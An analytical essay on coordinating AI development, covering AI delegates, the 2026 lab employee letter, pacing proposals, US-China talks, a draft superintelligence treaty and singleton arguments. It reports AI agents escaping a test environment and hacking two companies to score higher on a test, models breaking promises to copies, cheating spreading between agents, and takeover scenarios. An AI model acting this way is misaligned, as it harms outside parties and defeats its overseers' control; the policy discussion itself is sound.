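Krier's reply assumes that the residents' agents are roughly as good as the factory's. He observes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, but an agent's owner can often get better results by paying for a stronger model or more computing time. Shahidi and colleagues also expect the outcome to depend on how capable a person's agent is, and on whether it can work across platforms or only within one. A shop that supplies its customers' agents, for example, has little reason to help those customers buy elsewhere.

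A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute website warned that someone with a stronger agent might cheat the payment system itself and then outwit or bribe the regulator. The reader added that the gap between the best and worst agents could be far wider than the gap between people.

People can reduce this disadvantage by pooling their money. If each of the 10,000 residents pays $10, the coalition has $100,000 to spend on its agent, and a factory with $1 million at stake would probably not spend much more. Unequal agents are therefore most harmful where people bargain alone, as they usually do with an employer or an insurer. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer's agent studies a customer's eating habits and offers her a discount if she lets her own agent steer her away from sugar. He presents this as a gentler alternative to a sugar tax, but the customer may not find it gentler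 if the insurer knows everything she eats and has the better negotiator.

Krier would give everyone a basic agent, as courts provide public defenders, or issue vouchers like those that Swedish families use to choose schools. He would reserve the most generous support for matters such as voting, health care and education, and he also considers a basic allowance of computing power for everyone to use as they like. He expects the cost to fall as the technology becomes common. But governments would have to pay for the agents, and a government that needs its citizens less has less reason to fund agents they could use to challenge it.

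### Who gets them first

Forethought expects companies to adopt the tools quickly, because faster deals pay for themselves, and expects governments and whole societies to lag. Facilitation, negotiation and arbitration may need a lot of computing power at first, so by default they could help wealthy organisations before anyone else. Diplomats will probably adopt the tools later than businesses, even though some of the highest stakes are in diplomacy. So the five manufacturers might have excellent delegates for a few years before their million customers have any.

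Governments sometimes move quickly. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's programme thesis by Obadia describes agents that would mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf, although funding this research does not mean the government is close to using the results. Chinese police moved much faster in the study by Beraja and colleagues, typically buying more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. That technology strengthened the police, whereas many tools that would strengthen citizens would constrain the officials who have to approve them.

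To strengthen democratic oversight, Forethought proposes that AI systems in a secure environment read an institution's internal records, compare them with its public statements and report contradictions without releasing the records. Forethought cites the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that better oversight might have prevented. Carrying out the proposal in full would probably need new laws, which the institutions under inspection would have reason to oppose. Forethought therefore suggests beginning with watchdogs that already have access, such as the inspectors general of US government agencies, who could use AI to check whether an agency had good grounds for withholding documents from the public.

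## Attempts to coordinate on AI itself

The companies that build the most capable AI systems face much the same choice as the owners on Alexander's lake. They might all be safer if they slowed down together, but a company that slows alone loses ground to the rest. In 2026 many of the people who run these companies began to say so in public, and Axios described their position in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

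On 4 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first leading developer to call for a worldwide pause mechanism. The company said a real pause would require several developers in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (Philstar, 2026). These conditions don't cover what would happen to a company that secretly started again.

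On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

### What 1,224 employees agreed on

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,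 and Meta*, stressed that the tools are meant to be used only if a slowdown becomes necessary.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed the letter within a day or so, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. One count on the day of publication found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. Hardly anyone signed from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

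Through the letter, staff at rival companies learned that many of their counterparts shared their worry and that it was safe to admit it. Artir expected a family dinner to do the same for the unhappy subjects of Alexander's imaginary dictatorship. Finding partners, the first step of coordination, went remarkably well.

It went well partly because the letter put off the second step, agreeing on terms. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagree. One OpenAI signatory said he was not in favour of stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, wanted the option of an indefinite ban on AI development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean escaped test models when signatories mean human extinction. Mowshowitz accepts that the wording is deliberately ambiguous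 and thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer names. He is probably right, but a slowdown needs a trigger, a length and a list of forbidden activities, and people who signed for different reasons may want different ones.

### Rivals who may not be allowed to agree

Competition law was an obstacle to agreements between AI companies before anyone discussed terms. A court might treat an agreement between rival firms to hold back better products like a cartel, since customers would lose something they wanted to buy. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already reported concern inside the companies that working together on safety would attract regulators. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged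 the companies to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), but state lawmakers cannot promise that federal authorities will not act against the companies.

A company can still try to bind itself. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Nobody outside the company can enforce this promise, and OpenAI decides which rivals qualify.

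In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He proposes three steps, not necessarily in order, to get around these obstacles. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can examine the training process as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

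Amodei was unconvinced by earlier calls for a pause because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 had little ability to deceive or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

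Altman and Musk, whose companies had the most reason to distrust the proposal, both responded favourably. Checking has since advanced the furthest of the four steps. Anthropic had committed to accepting the evaluators whether or not other companies did, and in October it gave employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic said in its announcement that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. But the evaluators can only check promises that a company has made, and the companies have not agreed on a speed limit.

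Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says it also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The terms cover how carefully the companies build AI but don't limit how fast they build it. The companies' commitment to these terms is also weak, since the accord is only "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether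 to make it law.

### Who would gain from a speed limit

Amodei has long hoped that competition could reward caution. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This is like shoppers paying extra for fish from farms with filters. If the premium exceeded the $299 a month that an owner gains by not filtering, every owner on the lake would filter without a pact. Amodei concedes that this "race to the top" works best for whichever company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. By the autumn he no longer thought this approach was enough.

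His November essay therefore proposes a federal law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build its successors, and pacing. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. The law would get American companies through the last three steps together, because Congress would set the terms, evaluators would check compliance and courts would punish violations. It would also remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

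Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states would get ahead, the benefits are too great to give up, and developers can build AI safely. But on 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

One reason is the suspicion that Anthropic would benefit. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry shapes its regulation to its own advantage. He was already making the charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), an investor on the podcast he co-hosts claimed that month that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Axios reported in December that Sacks had used the same phrase about the November plan.

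The charge has some substance, because risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small developer a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic, and a freeze preserves the ranking of developers that exists when it begins. Karpf (2026), who wants much stricter regulation than Sacks does, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself even if Amodei's worries are sincere.

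But a waiting period most delays the company closest to building the next model and gives its competitors time to catch up, so it would be an odd request from a leader that only wanted to stay ahead. Altman's and Musk's support also counts against Sacks's objection, though both run companies that could afford the compliance costs. Congress could test the objection by exempting small developers and applying the waiting period only at the frontier.

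### Washington and Beijing

Limits on American AI companies would achieve little for long if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Both governments rejected a slowdown before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September. Forlini (2026), in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports Trump's view that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president. On the same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to preserve its lead in AI.

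That suspicion is understandable. Amodei says that pacing could give developers time without sacrificing the American lead, and he wants Washington to keep its controls on exports to China while it negotiates. Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind. Sacks's charge raises the same objection inside the United States, where rivals also suspect that a pause would keep the current leaders ahead.

The meeting nevertheless produced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel is useful because an AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory and attacks a Chinese company could look like a deliberate attack by the United States. It requires no inspection, since each side decides what to report. The two governments did not agree on terms for restraint.

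In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without saying which, and the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two men had also agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement issued after the talks included that agreement. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

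Writing the promise down would not have made it enforceable, but the two sides would have had to agree on its wording. A human is "involved" if an officer approves each strike, and also if an officer approves a list of a thousand targets at once and reviews nothing after that. Until the governments settle which they mean, neither can accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and inspectors would not know what to look for. The talks stalled at the second step even though both sides say they share the principle.

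The wider UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have moved more slowly. The Science Diplomat reported that on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so a single reluctant state can hold out for weaker terms.

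### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full what a much more ambitious deal might contain. The researchers, who work at MIRI, believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. Their draft would stop progress towards it for as long as safety research takes, perhaps decades, while people kept using existing AI.

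The draft begins with two negotiators, the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both paused without other countries, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two powers would therefore offer other countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and sanction those that refused.

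The main limits apply to the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored building. At a realistic 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper limit, so small laboratories could do little harm unobserved. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 chips, which would reach the upper limit in 28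 hours and could perform about 300 times that much computation in a year. The treaty therefore relies on finding nearly all existing chips, and it also restricts research.

If a country were building superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with sanctions and visa bans and disrupt the project if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and end the American technological lead. They argue that a 10 per cent risk of extinction justifies these drawbacks. The case for the treaty therefore depends on how dangerous the signatories think superintelligence is, and a reader who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent could reasonably reject it.

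"An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" (2025) argues that its proposed agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at once, but that future advances in AI could undermine it. The paper also says that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Throttling as leverage

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. For example, Washington could threaten to tighten its existing limits on sales of advanced chips to China.

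Suppose, for illustration, that racing is worth 10 to China, because it might overtake the United States, and that a pact keeping it second for good is worth 7. China would refuse the pact. If the United States could credibly threaten throttling that would reduce the value of racing by 4, to 6, China would sign. A fairer pact would need a smaller threat. If the pact let China close part of the gap and was therefore worth 9, any threatened loss greater than 1 would be enough.

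The threat has to be believable, but withholding chips would also hurt the United States, which would lose sales. If withholding them left Washington 3 worse off and China raced anyway, Washington would have reason to carry out the threat only if it valued slowing China's AI industry, or a reputation for keeping its word, at more than 3. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers need.

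Throttling might be more useful after a deal than before it. In Gan's model of a pause, the only punishment for cheating is a race that the victim may be too frightened to start. Withholding chips is costly but does not make an AI catastrophe more likely, so a government could threaten it more believably. Throttling would therefore help with the fourth step, commitment, as well as the second. But a reluctant country that signs under threat has a reason to cheat as soon as it thinks nobody is looking, so the deal would need closer inspection than one both sides wanted.

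### Does it take a disaster?

Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, expects governments to agree on durable rules for AI only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a binding treaty. China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights and training methods. International bodies lack enforcement powers, and countries increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard to agree on when a danger is serious enough to act.

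Money also makes coordination harder. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a government that ordered a slowdown might cause share prices to fall, and voters would notice that long before any improvement in safety.

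The events of summer 2026 give this view some support. The break-in at Hugging Face did little economic damage. The letter, the accord and the incident channel followed it, and none of them legally requires anyone to slow down. A larger shock might achieve more. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

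Waiting for a crisis is dangerous, though. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to come as models improve. A useful crisis would have to be bad enough to make governments act but mild enough to leave them able to. Nobody can ensure that, and a frightened government might race harder instead.

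The more hopeful forecasts are modest. The title of an Atlantic Council article, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), adds that readers shouldn't count them out either. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Both articles appeared shortly before the September meeting, and events so far have supported them. The two governments had publicly dismissed a slowdown, yet within days they set up a dialogue and an incident channel. Chatham House's claim that rivalry had stalled discussion no longer holds, but its claim about enforceable rules still does.

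### What AI has contributed

No public account of these negotiations describes an AI mediator finding a compromise or an AI auditor checking a promise, and the evaluators inside Anthropic are people. Officials and company staff may well have used chatbots to draft papers, but that would save time and do little to change what governments will accept.

AI has affected the talks mainly by frightening the participants. Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and their effective coordination was one reason people tried to coordinate in 2026. AI is also shortening the time available for talks. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and faster research leaves diplomats less time between generations of models. Leicht and Singer conclude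 in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up.

The obstacle so far has been mainly political. By October, American companies had partners and a way to check one another, but they lacked permission to agree and a government willing to bind them. The United States and China have not agreed to limit anything, so they have not begun to dispute how to count chips. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, better inspection tools would not have saved any of the 2026 proposals.

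A confidential AI auditor that both the United States and China trusted would weaken China's objection to inspection. It would not address China's objection to staying second in AI, or change the position of an American administration that prefers not to regulate. American companies could try using such an auditor to inspect one another first. They already admit human evaluators, they have secrets worth protecting, and a court could award them damages if the auditor leaked.

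## A single guiding superintelligence or AI-assisted agreement among many

Scott Alexander predicted in 2014 that people's ability to coordinate would improve but still fall short of what new technology would require. The 2026 talks have so far produced no binding limit on AI, which does little to refute him. His remedy was the Gardener, a superintelligence that would steer the world and stop destructive competition. The alternative is agreement among many parties who use AI to find partners, settle terms, check compliance and make binding commitments. Alexander thought no such agreement could be enough, but some of his reasons are much stronger than others.

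### The case for a Gardener

Alexander begins with the multipolar trap, which no competitor can escape alone by behaving well. He imagines a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his sweatshop workers more. Higher wages would raise his prices, so cheaper rivals would drive him out of business, even if many of them also wanted to pay more.

A government can impose a minimum wage on all employers, but people in government compete for office and promotion, so they fall into traps of their own. The United States limits the damage by dividing power among branches and levels of government, while Saudi Arabia gives it to one man. Alexander thinks people underrate the argument for monarchy. A king has already won every contest in his country, so no competitor pushes him to sacrifice anything. But everyone then depends on the king's character, and he might be a tyrant like Stalin.

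A wise king who bans dangerous research and shields his people from cut-throat markets still rules only one country. If his neighbours do neither, his country can lose to them, copy them or spend more and more of its wealth on keeping them out. Alexander concludes that only something with power over all the competitors, everywhere, can end the competition. He thinks superintelligence makes this possible, because a machine that can design a better machine could start a cycle so fast that it ends up far ahead of everyone else and can suppress its rivals for good. Such a machine could protect human values if it shared them, but he expects disaster if several machines reach that point together.

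The comparison with monarchy is the weakest part of this argument. Kings depend on generals, officials and rich families, and spend much of their time keeping them loyal. A superintelligence might not need generals, but it would probably run as many copies or subsystems that would all have to keep the same purpose indefinitely. In the CT-Bench experiments, some models broke most of the promises they made to their own copies, so designers could not assume that unity.

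Alexander's point about the well-run country is stronger. It shows that a lasting solution can't leave serious competitors outside it, but not that the solution has to be a machine.

### A singleton need not be an AI

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies Alexander's Gardener with what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

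A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Its members could have very different aims and elect whoever sets its policy, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. Even a superintelligent singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background rules. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

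In one of Bostrom's examples, a moral code could spread across the world without a ruler if it required its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose each of 100 countries earns $1 billion a year from trade with each of the others. The code forbids a dangerous technology that would be worth $30 billion a year to any country that used it, and its followers trade only with one another. If *n* other countries follow the code, a country that joins them earns *n* billion dollars a year. A country that stays out earns 99 − *n* billion from trade with other outsiders, plus 30 billion from the technology.

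Joining therefore pays only if at least 65 other countries have joined. If fewer have, members do better to leave and the group falls apart; otherwise, every outsider does better to join. Once all 100 countries follow the code, a country that leaves gives up $99 billion of trade for a $30 billion technology. Such a code could sustain cooperation without a world government, but only if its followers could verify who was keeping it and enough countries joined at the start. Real countries differ in size, so a few large economies might be enough to start it.

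Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. The trend is weak evidence, since the UN has gone from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up.

### Betting on one AI

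People can correct today's AI systems because people still hold most of the power. A Gardener would have to be aligned with what people want on the first attempt, because an AI that can prevent any threat to its supremacy can also stop its makers from repairing it, and would have reason to if its goals were slightly wrong. Its makers could practise only on weaker systems, which might behave differently. They could keep a way to switch it off, but then whoever controlled the switch would hold the highest power in the world, with the AI as their tool.

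Obedience alone would not make a superintelligence safe. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that an extremely powerful, obedient AI could do great damage if it served a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons capable of killing nearly everyone.

Someone also has to choose the Gardener's values. Carlsmith examines the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's picture, almost any sufficiently capable agent would want to rule the universe if doing so were easy enough, so an AI takeover is bad because the AI has the wrong values. Carlsmith observes that each human faction could make the same complaint about a Gardener another faction built. Everyone would prefer a ruler who shares their values, and the closest match is usually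 themselves. People developed checks and balances, individual rights and open societies partly because they learned to distrust rulers who were certain of their own good intentions.

The Gardener could instead take its goals from everyone. Its founders would then have to agree on whose votes count, how to combine them and what a majority may not do to a minority. Groups often fail to agree on terms even when much less is at stake, and here the losers might never be able to reopen the question.

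A singleton's errors might be permanent, because the forces that now limit bad governments would disappear. Bostrom notes that a stagnant state can fall behind a competitor, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions can reach it, and more successful societies can inspire reform. A singleton would have no outside world to exert these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. In *Earth: A Status Report*, Robin Hanson argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for decaying systems, and that global governance may well decay too. He adds that central rulers might be reluctant to let people settle distant places that would be harder to control. Nobody can test these claims, because the world has never had a single government. An AI might maintain itself far better than a bureaucracy does, but it would then preserve its founders'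 mistakes too.

The race to build the Gardener is itself a coordination problem. Suppose two developers can each build one in a year, with a 40 per cent chance that it goes fatally wrong, or in two years, with a 10 per cent chance. Whoever finishes first rules the world, and if both take the same time, each is equally likely to finish first. Each developer values its own successful Gardener at 100, its rival's at 30 and a failure at 0.

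| Choices | First developer's expected value | Second developer's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Both take two years | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Only the first rushes | 60 | 18 |
| Both rush | 39 | 39 |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. This result depends on how much each dislikes the other's Gardener. If a developer valued its rival's success more than a third as much as its own, it would rather wait, provided it trusted the rival to wait too.

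Yudkowsky's plan is for somebody to use AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. To show roughly how much power this would take, he gives the example of burning all the world's AI chips, which he says he doesn't advocate. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do. Rivals who feared the answer might attack before the group was ready.

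### Many delegates under one law

Krier would avoid this contest by leaving no one in overall control. He thinks the idea of AI as one all-knowing mind repeats an old mistake about central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners cannot know what millions of people know about their own circumstances, because much of that knowledge appears only in the choices people make. Krier also thinks that running the most general model on every task would cost too much, so companies will turn general models into many smaller, specialised ones.

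Hayek's argument is a strong objection to a Gardener that decided how much steel to make. It is a much weaker objection to one that enforced a few rules and left the rest to markets, or one that could consult everyone's AI delegate before acting.

Krier's stronger argument is that aligning one central AI is a single gamble in which failure would be catastrophic, whereas millions of people with their own AI delegates would be running a vast number of experiments at once. A delegate that served its owner badly would do limited harm, and the owner could replace it. He doesn't think anybody can solve alignment once and for all, any more than the inventors of writing could have guaranteed that people would write the truth.

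Krier's delegates would answer to three layers of authority. The law comes first, so no delegate may help its owner commit fraud or hire a killer. Within the law, each provider sets terms of service, and customers who dislike them can leave. Within those terms, the delegate serves its owner. The state would stop trying to plan outcomes and become what he calls a "framework guarantor", defining property rights, enforcing contracts, punishing crime and protecting constitutional rights.

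The safety of this arrangement depends on the delegates having different faults. Krier himself expects many of them to be built on a few foundation models. One hidden flaw in such a model could appear in millions of delegates, and there might be too few sound ones to contain the rest. In Vaid's networks, one agent's cheat spread even to agents that seldom cheated on their own.

Krier also expects competition to weed out bad agents, since nobody wants an agent that games its instructions. Nielsen's account of how markets supply safety suggests this will work where the danger is immediate, visible and borne by the customer, as it was with the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Its sales never recovered after three crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets did much worse with leaded petrol, asbestos and carbon dioxide, whose harm was slow,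 hard to see or spread over many people. An owner would probably notice an agent that wasted her money, but she would have little reason to replace one that made her richer by exploiting strangers, as the pricing agents did.

### Someone who cannot be paid off

Krier concedes that his delegates cannot bargain with someone who intends to release a pathogen. He calls a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation a "recipe for ruin", and expects the state to ban the activity and use the same AI tools to enforce the ban.

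Nielsen defines a recipe for ruin as a simple, cheap set of instructions that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He expects that people will eventually find one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would probably make this happen sooner. As a warning, he cites the scientists who accidentally made mousepox much more lethal. Many economists doubt the idea. He suspects this is because their training gives them less sense of how much destructive power may remain undiscovered in the physical world, though that wouldn't show that they are wrong.

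No single state can guarantee safety, because pathogens cross borders. Suppose 190 states each have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt on their own territory over a decade, and their failures are independent. The chance that all succeed is only 15 per cent. If each state's chance were 99.99 per cent, the overall chance would be 98 per cent. The worst-prepared states matter most, so stronger states would have to help or compel them.

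Defences can stop a recipe from being catastrophic. Nielsen notes that a germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and that it matters which technologies arrive first. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new diseases early and writing secure software would all help, and Krier's coalitions could pay for some of this. But Nielsen also considers recipes that would defeat nearly any defence, such as an easily made machine or organism that copies itself until it has consumed the environment. The only protection would be to stop the research that leads to such recipes, everywhere and indefinitely, which would require strong global enforcement. Carlsmith treats this situation, which Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, as a special case. If no such recipes exist, Krier's lighter framework might be enough.

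### Making victory less valuable

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that when AI promises to expand resources enormously, rivals have less reason to seize control, because a fair share becomes worth nearly as much as a dominant one. He assumes, as economists often do, that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same. Suppose two rivals each hold half of the world's resources, and each can either accept half of the expanded total or try to take 90 per cent of it. A rival that tried and failed would have only what it has now.

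| Growth in total resources | Doublings from accepting half | Doublings from taking 90% | Chance of failure at which the grab stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 4.2 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10.8 | 8% |

Taking 90 per cent is always worth about 0.85 of a doubling more than accepting half, but the amount at risk grows with the size of the expansion. A rival might rationally risk a conflict it expects to lose when growth is modest, but with thousandfold growth even a small chance of failure is enough to deter it. Trying to take 90 per cent would be even less attractive if the war destroyed existing wealth.

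The same reasoning could slow the race to build a Gardener. If the loser still received a tenth of a world a thousand times richer, its wealth would double 7.6 times, compared with 10.8 times if it won and took 90 per cent. The rival's Gardener would then be worth about 70 per cent as much to each side as its own, far above the one-third at which waiting becomes attractive.

However, the loser would have to trust the winner to share, and a winner with no remaining rivals is the hardest party to hold to an agreement. Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others and fears about security remain problems. His argument also depends on leaders seeing the whole expansion as one decision. A government that decides year by year, with resources growing by a few per cent, faces a worse situation than the one in the top row of the table.

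Drexler's *Security without dystopia* (2024) proposes structured transparency in response to the fear that safety will require mass surveillance. The proposal applies the principle of the confidential AI auditor more widely and lets people withdraw permissions they have given. Governments could give one another evidence about their weapons, and citizens could accept some monitoring without creating a central store of information that a future tyrant could use. Structured transparency faces the same unsolved problems of reliability and trust as the auditor.

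In his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler also argues that people can use AI systems smarter than themselves to ensure safety without trusting them. For example, separate systems could propose a design, search it for faults and produce evidence that people or simpler programs can check. But someone could still build a system that acts on its own. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic assessment, finds that he leaves several important questions underexplored, including when people would still want such agents, how economic power would concentrate and how the future he describes could fail.

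People who hope for a gradual path to a good outcome imagine coalitions of people and AI systems that use easy bargaining and good verification to find deals that benefit everyone, then put part of the gains into common defences. Success would make a coalition safer and more attractive to join, and as it grew it would be able to build more defences. They worry as much about one actor seizing control as about competition wearing everything down, and they think the path between the two is narrow.

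Hopes for agreement among many depend on no one gaining a decisive lead and on defence not costing too much more than attack. Suppose a coalition holds 90 per cent of the world's resources, an attacker puts the other 10 per cent into weapons, and every dollar of attack takes three dollars to stop. The coalition would survive by spending a third of its wealth on defence. If it took nine dollars, the coalition would have to spend everything. Better verification helps by letting a country prove that its preparations are purely defensive, so that its neighbours don't respond by building weapons. The hope that an attacker would find it easier to expand into empty territory than to fight is less convincing, because something that copies itself fast enough would do both.

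### Five tests

The best argument for a guiding superintelligence is that it could stop one person who knows how to cause a catastrophe. If aligned, it could watch every laboratory and act within seconds. It would also be watching everyone else, though it might disclose nothing about them. AI delegates cannot stop such a person by bargaining. An agreement among states could, if every member enforced it well, but everyone's protection would depend on the member with the weakest enforcement.

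A guiding superintelligence could also bind outsiders without asking them, whereas an agreement has to make joining worthwhile or refusal painful. Nielsen's best example of an agreement is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Every UN member state ratified it without a world government. But DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the chemicals, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to profit from selling them. Countries that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute that offered the same military advantage. Trade benefits might persuade most of them to join, but a coalition would need sanctions or force against a determined holdout, as Scher and colleagues recognise in their draft treaty.

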